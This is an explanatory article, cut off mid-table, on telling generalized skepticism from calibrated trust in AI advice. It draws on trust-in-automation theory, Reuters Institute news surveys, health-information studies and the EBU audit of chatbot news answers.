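# Generalized skepticism and calibrated trust in AI advice: how to tell them apart

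## Trust, reliance and the two kinds of doubt

People take advice from sources that are sometimes wrong and that they cannot fully check, such as editors who choose the top news stories, algorithms that rank posts in a feed, and chatbots like ChatGPT. Researchers in psychology, communication and human-computer interaction call trust in a source *calibrated* when it matches the source's record. Surveys also show that people who doubt one way of selecting news tend to doubt the others, which researchers call generalized skepticism. Someone who doubts a chatbot may therefore be responding to its mistakes, or may simply doubt most things. Researchers cannot tell which from a questionnaire that asks only how much the person trusts the chatbot.

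### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which a person expects a source to be right or to serve them well. Reliance is behavior, meaning whether, or how far, the person acts on what the source says. Reliability is a fact about the source, how often it is right on a specified kind of question, measured in a stated unit, such as 80% of answers to questions about tax law.

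The standard account of how trust and reliance relate comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or exposure to risk. Lee and See distinguished these using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. An operator can therefore trust a machine and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

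In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that one person may have to rely on a system they don't much trust, while another may highly trust a system that agrees with them without ever assessing its advice. A trust rating is therefore weak evidence of whether someone followed the advice at the right moments. Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

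Reliability is also narrower than trustworthiness. *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses an international standard that lists reliability as one component of trustworthiness, along with privacy, accountability and several others. Even if a chatbot had always been accurate, a person could refuse to ask it medical questions because the company stores users' questions, without misjudging its accuracy.

### Skepticism and cynicism

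Skepticism is a readiness to doubt a claim and to look for reasons or evidence before accepting it. Cynicism is distrust that persists regardless of evidence about the particular source or claim. A skeptic who reads a surprising headline looks for a second report, which can settle the matter either way, while a cynic distrusts the headline even if a second report confirms it.

Interviews with news audiences show how this looks in ordinary life. Park, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring responses to mainstream news among heavy and non-news users*, talked to 40 Australians in late 2022. Twenty were heavy users, who followed the news more than once a day, and twenty were non-users, who did so less than once a month or never. Among the heavy users Park and colleagues found three ways of dealing with dubious news:

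- "Pragmatic skepticism" means holding off judgment until one has checked. People in this group compared several outlets before making up their minds.
- "Selective trust" means relying on a few familiar sources. One woman trusted only the public broadcaster, ABC, and actively distrusted everything else.
- "Generalized cynicism" means suspecting the whole news environment without checking much of it. One woman thought that her news app posted stories quickly and did not follow up on their truth. She kept using it because it was easy, and did not necessarily verify the stories herself.

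The non-users also differed from one another. Some, the "critically conscious", had dropped mainstream news largely because it was so negative, but researched topics that mattered to them on official or specialist sites. Others, the "cynically disengaged", were convinced that governments and media owners control the news, and relied on family, friends and local Facebook pages instead.

The study included 20 heavy users, who read the news several times a day, and 20 non-users, who hardly read it at all. Despite this difference, the two groups reported almost the same level of trust. Ten heavy users and nine non-users said they distrusted news in general, while five heavy users and six non-users said they trusted it.

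Park and colleagues stress that one person can show several of these types, and they use the same man to illustrate both selective trust and generalized cynicism. They also write in their abstract that all three heavy-user responses tend to lead to fact-checking, but they describe the cynics as people who mostly do not check. Nobody scored the outlets for accuracy, so the interviews cannot show whose doubt was justified. For example, the woman who trusts only ABC may have picked the best source in the country or may just have grown up with it.

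The survey study *Constructive Skepticism, Dysfunctional Cynicism?* (Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues, 2021) treated skepticism as criticism of how well journalists perform, such as the complaint that they exaggerate, and cynicism as a blanket charge that they manipulate the public. In a representative German sample, skepticism was associated with higher trust in the media and cynicism with lower trust. This may be because skeptics see the flaws but tolerate them as exceptions, though the correlation does not show which attitude produced the other.

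Tsfati and Barnoy (2025), in *Media Cynicism, Media Skepticism and Automatic Media Trust*, object to separate scales because they allow the odd result that one person scores high on both. They instead put everyone on a single line from automatic rejection to automatic trust, which brings out a fault that cynics and automatic believers share and that separate scales miss. Tsfati and Barnoy found that both groups judged the media along partisan lines, while skeptics' judgments were independent of their politics. Tamar Wilner and co-authors found that more cynical people were also more likely to believe misinformation, while people who knew more about news were more skeptical and less cynical (University of Kansas, *Study finds people more cynical toward news more likely to believe misinformation*).

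### What it means for trust to fit

Lee and See use the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits a machine's capabilities. The terms are easiest to understand if trust is expressed as the percentage of answers a person expects to be right.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a tool matches the tool's capability. If a tool is right 70% of the time, a person who expects 70% is well calibrated. A person who expects 90% overtrusts it, and one who expects 40% distrusts it (later writers often say "undertrusts").

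*Resolution* is how well a person's trust distinguishes better tools from worse ones. If three tools are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and a person expects 68%, 70% and 72%, their average expectation is correct. But their trust differs by only 4 points across tools whose accuracy differs by 40, so they would be nearly as willing to use the worst tool as the best.

*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity judges each of the car's features separately, for example trusting the lane-keeping but doubting the parking assistant. High temporal specificity means trust changes with conditions, so the same driver trusts the lane-keeping less in snow.

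Judging whether trust is calibrated means comparing it with reliability, but the two are often not measured in comparable units. If a researcher measures trust with a seven-point questionnaire and reliability with a benchmark score, a gap between the two may come from the instruments as much as from the person. *CRiDiT* (2026) raises this problem for systems meant to correct users' trust automatically. Researchers also disagree on terms. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 papers and found "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance", "warranted trust" and several other labels, often with more than one definition each. It proposes that trust is appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness.

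### Matching by luck

An equality of that kind leaves out how the person came to hold the belief. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) includes this in its definition of warranted trust. In that paper, people always trust a system to keep a particular "contract", such as making correct predictions or not discriminating by race. Their trust is warranted when the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. This means that if someone could in principle change that ability, the person's trust would change too. If it would not, the trust is unwarranted.

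Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts an AI model because it has a polished interface. A company with a large budget tends to buy both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together, but neither causes the other. Suppose the user expects the model to be right 80% of the time because it looks professional, and it is in fact right 80% of the time. Then an update lowers its accuracy to 50% but leaves the interface unchanged. The user still expects 80%, because that expectation was based on the interface. As Jacovi and colleagues say, a trustworthy model can receive unwarranted trust, and nobody will notice as long as the model stays good.

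The same reasoning applies to distrust. Someone who dismisses every chatbot will be right about the bad ones. But Jacovi and colleagues would call that distrust warranted only if the chatbot's failings caused it, and this person would have dismissed a good chatbot too. They also distinguish distrust, which involves a belief about the system, from a mere lack of trust, which is possible without ever having thought about the system.

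A user can have warranted trust in an AI system without inspecting how it works. According to Jacovi and colleagues, this trust can be based on expert opinion, a track record in use or results on test sets, provided the evaluation is sound. A person who stops using a chatbot after reading a careful audit has responded to evidence, even if they never caught an error themselves.

Because the definition concerns what *would* happen if the system got better or worse, no single survey can show whether trust meets it. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, changing the system's real quality (by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with one that is always right), and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. They add that people must have something to lose, because they think a question about trust in a trivial task does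 not measure trust.

### Four users and one adviser

Suppose that four people rely differently on an adviser that gives each of them 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. User A accepts every answer. User B accepts half at random. User C accepts 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. User D rejects every answer.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions (of 100) |
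|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 48 | 2 | 50 | 66 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A correct decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. B and C both accept 50 answers, so a researcher who recorded only the acceptance rate, or an average level of trust that tracked it, would call them equally trusting. But 10 of the answers B accepts are wrong, compared with only 2 of C's, so C can tell good advice from bad to some extent and B cannot. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, has formulas that separate this ability from a general tendency to accept answers.

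The last column can mislead, because A makes the most correct decisions with no discrimination at all. A's score is just the adviser's 80%. C discriminates but is too cautious, and rejects 32 right answers.

Which user does best depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose rejecting a right answer does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *k* units. A's total harm is 20*k*, B's is 40 + 10*k*, C's is 32 + 2*k*, and D's is 80. C does better than A once *k* passes about 1.8. At *k* = 4, the totals for A, B and D are all 80, and C's is 40. Above *k* = 24, even C does worse than D. So if a wrong answer could kill someone, a person might reject every answer from an adviser that is right 80% of the time without being a cynic. D's record alone isn't enough to tell whether D is a cynic or is responding to high stakes. One would have to see what D does when the adviser improves or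 the stakes fall.

### Three levels at which trust can follow reliability

C's skill applies to single answers. Trust can also match reliability at broader levels, and a person can succeed at one level and fail at another.

The coarsest level is *between sources*, where people trust a better newspaper, search engine or chatbot more than a worse one. The woman who trusts only ABC makes this kind of distinction, whether or not her ranking is right. Generalized skepticism raises the possibility that some people hardly make such distinctions.

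The next level is distinguishing *between kinds of question put to one source*. If a chatbot is right on 95% of questions about geography and 50% of requests for citations, in equal numbers, its average is 72.5%. Someone who expects 72.5% for both is calibrated about the chatbot overall but underestimates it on geography and overestimates it on citations. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is right only half the time overall but more often for some groups of loan applicants. A loan officer who knows which groups has good reason to trust it for them. One of the Australian interviewees also reasoned by topic. He believed reports of river floods, because anyone could go and look, but was less sure about Covid vaccines.

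Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about chatbot answers that sound plausible but are false. Among users, 49% said these errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. The first group is hard to interpret because it could include both people who dismissed the errors and people who had expected them. About 11% said they deliberately adjust their trust to the situation. One would never trust ChatGPT on complex questions outside their own knowledge but relied on it for everyday ones. Another trusted an answer fully when a mistake would not matter, and at 70 to 80% when it had to be correct.

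Ryser and colleagues count both as calibration, but the second case does not look like calibration. A chatbot does not become more accurate because a mistake would matter less to its user. The stakes change how sure the user needs to be before acting (the *k* of the four-user example). Adjusting for them is a sensible rule for reliance, but it does not show whether trust follows accuracy.

The finest level is *between single answers*, where a person accepts one answer and rejects another from the same source on the same kind of question. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) sets a goal close to this level, that users recognize when a system is more or less reliable and adapt to it, rather than trusting it more or less on average. People also need the most information at this level, because a source's overall record does not show which of its answers are wrong.

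Calibrating trust at any level requires someone to know which answers were right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that many real decisions have no such answers to check against. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The tool was reliable about distance, but the hiker also had to decide whether to keep walking at all. Advice can also change what a person wants, which changes the standard for judging the advice. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems and object to its use everywhere else. News involves both kinds of problem. Anyone can check whether a river flooded, but some of the Australian non-users complained that the media ignored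 their town, and no record of accuracy can settle how much coverage a town deserves.

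## What surveys find about editors, algorithms and chatbots

The term "generalized skepticism" comes from *Generalised Scepticism* (2018), a study of how people in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States deal with news on social media. Editors and journalists choose which stories to publish, and the platform's algorithm then chooses which of these to show each user, based on what the user and their friends have done before. Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, asked people about both kinds of selection in focus groups and an online survey.

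Most people did not understand exactly how algorithms filter the news, but they did not accept the results uncritically, because they doubted every kind of selection. Fletcher and Nielsen found that those who doubted editors tended to doubt algorithms too. The Reuters Institute's *How do people feel about news selected by algorithms on social media?* points out that many observers had assumed the opposite, that people who are unhappy with journalists trust algorithms instead.

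*Editors vs algorithms* (Goodman, 2016) describes focus groups that the institute held in the same four countries. Most participants had never thought much about who or what chose their news, but they could give reasons for their preferences when asked. Those who preferred algorithms believed that algorithms had no political agenda and offered a wider range of sources. Those who preferred editors, mainly older and less technical people, valued their expertise, and one pointed out that a reader with a complaint can write to the editor. Few of these reasons concern how often the selected stories turn out to be true.

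### The question and its answers

The Reuters Institute also asks about news selection in its Digital News Report, an annual international survey. Thurman, Moeller and colleagues (2018), in *My friends, editors, algorithms, and I*, give the full wording from 2016, when 53,314 people in 26 countries answered. Respondents first read that every news website, app or social network decides what to show them, and that either editors or computer algorithms can make the decision. They then saw three statements, each calling one method "a good way to get" news, and marked their agreement on a five-point scale. The methods were:

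- stories "selected for me by editors and journalists"
- stories selected automatically "on the basis of what I have consumed in the past"
- stories selected automatically "on the basis of what my friends have consumed"

"A good way to get news" can mean accurate, relevant, varied or convenient. A football fan may think an algorithm finds excellent football stories and still disagree with the statement because the algorithm never shows any politics. The answers therefore measure approval, which is looser than trust in the sense of expecting a source to be right. It is also impossible to score a method of selection as a "good way to get news" the way one can score a chatbot's answers about tax law.

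In the Reuters Institute's *Attitudes towards algorithms and their impact on news* (2023), 30% of respondents approved of news selection based on their own past consumption, 27% of selection by editors, and 19% of selection based on their friends' consumption. As many people disapproved of selection based on past consumption as approved of it, and about 40% did neither. Only selection based on friends' consumption met with clear disapproval, from 42%.

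Over the seven years from 2016, approval fell by 6 percentage points for past consumption and by 3 points for each of the other two methods. The share who answered "neither agree nor disagree" grew by 4 to 6 points while the share who disagreed stayed about the same, so people had become less sure but no more hostile.

Averages also hide large differences between countries. The Reuters Institute's *People Want Personalised Recommendations (Even as They Worry about the Consequences)* gives 2016 figures for six countries. In the United States, 37% approved of selection based on past consumption and 22% approved of selection by editors. In Germany, 36% approved of each.

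The evidence that the skepticism is *generalized* comes from the correlations between the three answers. In the 2023 survey, each pair correlated at about 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Few people liked selection by editors but disliked selection by past consumption. Even people who relied mainly on social media, search engines and aggregators were only 7 points more likely to approve of selection by past consumption than those who went straight to news sites.

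Low approval and correlated approval are separate findings. If everyone gave all three methods low marks, but how low varied at random, there would be widespread skepticism and no correlation. People who like everything raise the correlation just as much as people who dislike everything, so the same correlation could be described as generalized approval. The Reuters Institute found many people who like everything at the trusting end of its sample. Among those who strongly agreed that they could trust most news, 55% approved of selection by editors and 52% of selection by past consumption.

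### Chatbots

The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found the lowest trust in news since measurement began in 2015. According to its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 37% trust most news most of the time and 20% trust news from chatbots. In the United Kingdom, only 6% trust chatbots, the trade magazine Press Gazette reported.

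Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Only about one respondent in ten gets news from a chatbot in a given week, so the overall figure of 20% mostly reflects the opinions of people with no recent experience of getting news this way.

Users may trust chatbots more than non-users because they have learned from experience that chatbots work reasonably well, or because people who already trusted chatbots were more likely to start using them. The second explanation could account for the whole gap. Suppose that 20 people in 100 trust chatbots for news before trying one, and that nobody ever changes their mind. If 22% of the trusting people and 7% of the others start using chatbots, 10 people in 100 become users (4.4 + 5.6). Then 44% of users and about 17% of non-users trust chatbots, as in the survey.

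The Reuters Institute offers both explanations. It treats trust as one reason people turn to chatbots, but also takes users' higher trust as a sign that they think chatbots perform reasonably well. Some of its other findings make selection plausible. People who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news, and trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. The institute's explanation is that people come across news on social media while doing something else, whereas asking a chatbot for news is a deliberate choice. People who are extremely interested in news are also more likely to use chatbots for it (19%) than those who are not very interested (7%).

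People who tried a chatbot, caught it in errors and gave up also count as non-users. They learned from experience, but in a single survey they look the same as people who never trusted chatbots. To tell learning from selection, researchers would have to interview the same people before they start using a chatbot and again afterwards. Even then, a rise in trust would show only that people had responded to their experience, and they may not have noticed the chatbot's errors.

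### AI brands and AI search answers

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in June and July 2025. On average, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Google's Gemini and 12% each for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. In every country except Argentina, fewer people trusted ChatGPT than trusted the news.

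A low percentage here does not necessarily mean doubt, since many respondents had never heard of the product or had no opinion of it. The report also gives the share who trust each product minus the share who distrust it, which was +12 points for ChatGPT, +5 for Copilot and −4 for Meta AI. So about 17% distrusted ChatGPT, 7% distrusted Copilot and 16% distrusted Meta AI. The same share of people trusted Copilot and Meta AI, but more than twice as many distrusted Meta AI.

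The same survey asked about the AI-generated answers that search engines now place above their results. Just over half of respondents (54%) had seen one in the past week, and half of those people said they trusted such answers. That 50% is not directly comparable with the 29% for ChatGPT, which is a share of all respondents, so the gap does not show that people find search engines more trustworthy than chatbots.

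When people explained their trust in their own words, many mentioned speed, convenience or the amount of text an AI system draws on. None of these is a track record of accuracy, although one respondent came close to citing one by saying that the answer is "usually close to what I'm looking for". Many were more careful about health and politics, and said they used the AI answer as a first pass and then looked elsewhere. This finding comes from open comments, so it has no percentage. People may be more careful because they expect more errors on these subjects, or only because they have more to lose from one.

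### Who clicks through to the sources

AI search answers often link to their sources, so people who doubt an answer can easily check it. Of those who had seen such answers, 33% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked on the links, 37% that they sometimes did, and 28% that they rarely or never did. Suspicion doesn't seem to be the main reason people click, since 46% of those who trusted the answers clicked always or often, compared with only 20% of those who distrusted them.

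The institute suggests that people use the links mostly to read more. It adds that clicking could instead be what leads people to trust the answers, because they find that the source agrees. Many of those who distrust the answers may skip them and scroll down to the ordinary results, where they would be checking other sources without using the links. The low figure for this group therefore does not necessarily mean that they are cynics who doubt the answers without checking.

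In the 2026 survey, 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These figures include people who do not use the service. Only 9% used chatbots for news in these markets, so between a third and a half of those users say they always or often click through. The most common reason for clicking through from all three services was wanting more detail, given by 51% of chatbot users who click, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source.

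The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click, or may give the answer that makes them look conscientious. This matters here because most people think they ought to check their sources.

### Comfort with news made by AI

Surveys find almost equal support for editors and algorithms choosing the news, but people are much more comfortable with humans making it than with AI making it. In the 2023 survey, editors and selection by past consumption were 3 points apart. In the six-country survey, 62% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist, 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight, and 12% with news made entirely by AI, a gap of 50 points between the first and the last.

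People also distinguished between tasks. Just over half were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar (55%) or translating (53%), but only 26% were comfortable with AI making a realistic image where no photograph exists, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author. If people doubted AI regardless of what it was doing, their answers would not differ like this.

People can be uncomfortable with AI in news without doubting its accuracy. Someone may dislike an artificial newsreader because of the jobs involved, or because it feels false, and still expect every word it reads to be correct. Some of the discomfort does concern quality, since the share who expected AI to make news less trustworthy was 19 points higher than the share who expected it to make news more trustworthy. Experiments that change only an article's label can test whether people rate it lower when they believe AI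 wrote it.

Answers about newsroom practice show a general attitude more clearly. Only 33% thought that journalists always or often check what AI produces before publishing it. Hardly anyone outside a newsroom can know this, so people have to guess. Of those who strongly trust the news, 57% guessed that journalists regularly check, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it. The Reuters Institute partly attributes the low overall figure to cynicism about the news media as an institution, though people who distrust the news may have seen real mistakes that suggest careless checking. Yet 43% of respondents expected large differences in how responsibly news outlets would use AI, and 28% expected small ones.

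### Health information

In health, unlike news, there is often a right answer, and a wrong one can do harm. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants rated the trustworthiness of health information from each type of source they had used in the past year. The median was 4 out of 5 for every type, from search engines to chatbots.

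This is only weak evidence that participants trusted information regardless of its source, because the measure is coarse. A median of 4 means that the middle person chose "agree", so two sources could both have a median of 4 even if 55% of one source's users and 95% of the other's agreed that the information was trustworthy. Participants also rated only the sources they used, so people who avoided chatbots out of distrust did not rate them. In the 2026 news survey, people who did not use chatbots were the most doubtful.

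What people said they did with the information varied more than their ratings:

| Source | Users | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% |
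| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |

Yun and Bickmore conclude that people treat chatbots more cautiously than search engines. Chatbot users followed the advice less often, which fits with caution, but they also checked it less often, which does not. Differences in what people asked about may explain both results. Of the people who used chatbots for health information, 27% had asked about medication, compared with 51% of those who used search engines. Someone who asks a chatbot for a stretching routine has little reason to check the answer and may never get round to doing the stretches. There were also only 63 chatbot users, so the 48.4% who followed the advice has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

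Mendel, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, made a closer comparison, because all 281 of their American participants had used both chatbots and search engines for health questions. They also found no significant difference in trust, although participants rated chatbots as less useful, less biased and less likely to serve advertisers than search engines. Mendel and colleagues suggest that these judgments cancel out, because seeming competent raises trust in search engines and seeming biased or commercial lowers it. If so, people can give two sources the same trust rating while seeing clear differences between them, so equal ratings are poor evidence that someone's trust ignores the source.

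### How general the doubt is

The best evidence for a general attitude is still the correlation of 0.5 between people's views of different ways of selecting news. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in common, so views of editors statistically account for a quarter of the variation in views of algorithms, at least as these questions measure them. Knowing what someone thinks of editors therefore helps only a little in guessing what they think of algorithms, reducing the typical error by about 13% (since √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87).

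Some of the shared quarter may come from the questionnaire, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given and others tend to disagree. If this habit accounted for 20% of the variance in each answer, it would add 0.2 to every correlation, and only 0.3 of the observed 0.5 would reflect opinions about news. Thurman and colleagues also suggest that the answers may correlate more because the three statements belonged to the same group of questions, though they call the evidence for this effect weak.

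Random noise has the opposite effect. People answer a single vague question somewhat haphazardly, which makes any correlation look smaller than it is. If two answers to the same question, given a few weeks apart, correlated at only 0.7, the correlation between the underlying opinions would be 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, and the opinions would share about half their variance. The 20% and the 0.7 are both invented. To estimate the real values, researchers would need to word some statements the other way round ("editors leave out what matters to me") and interview the same people twice.

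Some evidence suggests that a habit of agreeing cannot explain everything. The 2016 survey also asked people whether they worried about personalized news, for example that it might make them miss important information. People who agree with everything would both worry and approve, but Thurman and colleagues found that those who worried more approved less of all three methods. The effects were small, and the statistical model held other answers constant, which may have already removed part of the habit's influence. People who fear that personalized news threatens their privacy should, if anything, think better of human editors, yet they thought slightly worse of editors too, which does point to a general attitude.

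Thurman and colleagues suggest that people with little trust in general are reluctant to let either people or computers choose their news. Trust in news predicted approval of all three methods of selection: by editors (coefficient 0.18), by past consumption (0.14) and by friends' consumption (0.11). A general lack of trust may have good grounds, so it is not necessarily cynicism.

#### Shared faults

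Editors and algorithms may have some of the same faults. An algorithm that ranks news can only choose among articles somebody has written, so a person who finds the reporting poor has a reason to doubt both. Publishers and platforms also both want attention they can sell to advertisers. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, majorities in 26 countries covered by the 2026 Digital News Report saw undue influence on the news from media owners (70%), politicians (70%) and advertisers (59%). People asked for examples of "fake news" in *News you don't believe* (Nielsen and Graves, 2017) named poor journalism, propaganda and some kinds of advertising more often than false information. These problems can appear in both newspapers and social media feeds.

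A pattern in the 2016 data fits this explanation well. People who doubted that the media were free of *commercial* influence approved less of all three methods, to almost the same degree (coefficients of 0.11 for editors, 0.10 for past consumption and 0.12 for friends' consumption). Those who doubted that the media were free of *political* influence approved less of editors (0.08) but hardly less of selection by past consumption (0.01). This fits because suspicion of commercial influence applies to publishers and platforms alike, while suspicion of political influence is mainly about newsrooms. Thurman and colleagues take the political result to mean that people partly separate the technology from the news organizations. They add that this may be too generous to platforms, which also restrict content when governments ask them to.

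Shared faults produce a correlation only if some people have seen more of them than others. Most of the disagreement is among people in the same country, who have largely the same newspapers and platforms to choose from, rather than between countries with better and worse media. In the model of Thurman and colleagues, differences between countries account for only about 3% to 6% of the variation that the other predictors leave unexplained. People in the same country may still read different outlets and get very different feeds, so their opinions could rest on experience, but the survey did not record what each person saw.

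#### Caution or cynicism

The Reuters Institute distinguishes generalized skepticism from cynicism. It takes some comfort from people's doubts about algorithms, because they suggest that people read their feeds with some caution. The worst fears about "filter bubbles", in which an algorithm shows people only what they already agree with, are based on the idea of a passive and gullible audience, which hardly describes people who doubt the algorithm.

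The surveys don't show whether these respondents read more carefully, because they asked people to rate methods of selection and didn't observe them reading. Someone may disapprove of Facebook's algorithm and still believe the next post it shows. In 2016 the institute described people's attitude to digital media as "very pragmatic", because they rely on services that they have doubts about. In Spain that year, 70% worried that personalized news would make them miss important information, and 40% thought selection by past consumption was a good way to get news, so at least 10% must have held both views. People with such doubts can still use a service heavily and check nothing, like the Australian woman who was suspicious of her news app but kept it because it was easy.

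People's ratings of particular news outlets are better evidence against cynicism than their opinions about how news is selected, because their ratings can be compared with others' ratings of the same outlets' quality. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments* cites research from the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in different outlets correlated strongly with the ratings of professional fact-checkers. There would be no such correlation if people distrusted every outlet equally. The correlation may not hold for most individuals, though. Averaging many people's ratings cancels out random errors, so the public may still rank outlets well as a group even if each person can barely tell good outlets from bad.

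Comparisons between countries are less reassuring. *Selective Trust in News* reports that many outlets in countries with a free press are trusted by only a small part of the public, while some of the most trusted outlets are in countries where the press has little freedom. High trust in those places may be undeserved, in which case more doubt would be an improvement. Both findings can be true, because people may rank the outlets in their own country correctly and still trust all of them too much or too little.

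## How reliable the sources are

Researchers need to measure how often a source is right before they can judge whether trust in it is calibrated. They have to choose questions, collect answers, decide what counts as an error and find people who can spot one. Each of these steps can change the measured accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### News answers from chatbots

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of chatbots on news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches by news audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Before each question, the broadcasters asked the assistant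 to use their reporting where possible.

Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked whether each answer was accurate, cited sources that supported its claims, kept opinion separate from fact, avoided adding its own slant, and gave enough context. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

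They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The most common significant issues were with sourcing (31% of answers), accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations (20%), and context (14%). In late May 2025, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

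It is tempting to read the 45% as an error rate and conclude that the assistants are right 55% of the time. But the EBU's own counts support several other figures, depending on what a "reliable" answer means:

| An answer is reliable if it has | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| no issue of any kind | 19% |
| no factual inaccuracy, however small | 50% |
| no significant issue of any kind | 55% |
| no significant factual inaccuracy | 81% |

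A person who expects 80% of answers to be right is well calibrated under the last definition but badly overtrusts the assistants under the other three.

Which assistant does worst also depends on the definition. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Nearly all of the difference came from sourcing. On factual accuracy alone, Gemini had the fewest significant issues, in 94 of 675 answers (14%), compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. So a user would have been right to trust Gemini's facts more than ChatGPT's, but Gemini's links much less.

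Results also depended heavily on the question. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU chose questions that most of the broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. A different 30 questions could easily have produced a much higher or lower total.

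The judges had a stake in the results because they worked for organizations whose reporting the assistants reuse, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to act on the problem. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the judges from favoring one over another, but they could still have been too harsh on all of them. Teams at each broadcaster rechecked every significant issue, which should have removed many false alarms but would not have caught errors that a journalist had missed.

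The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, so its results can be roughly compared over time. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be chance. The second round had fewer questions about breaking news, which assistants handle badly, because the organizers had to fix the questions further ahead. But the BBC had used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

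### Guessing and declining

The assistants in the EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. An assistant that answers nearly everything will be wrong on most of the questions it doesn't know the answer to, whereas one that admits ignorance does less damage. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this tendency with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It publishes two rates:

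- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The second rate leaves out questions the model got right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. This does not mean that Astra is wrong more than half the time. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

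Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly (the 70 is invented) and, for simplicity, neither gives partial answers. The first guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 30 questions and the second on 4%.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
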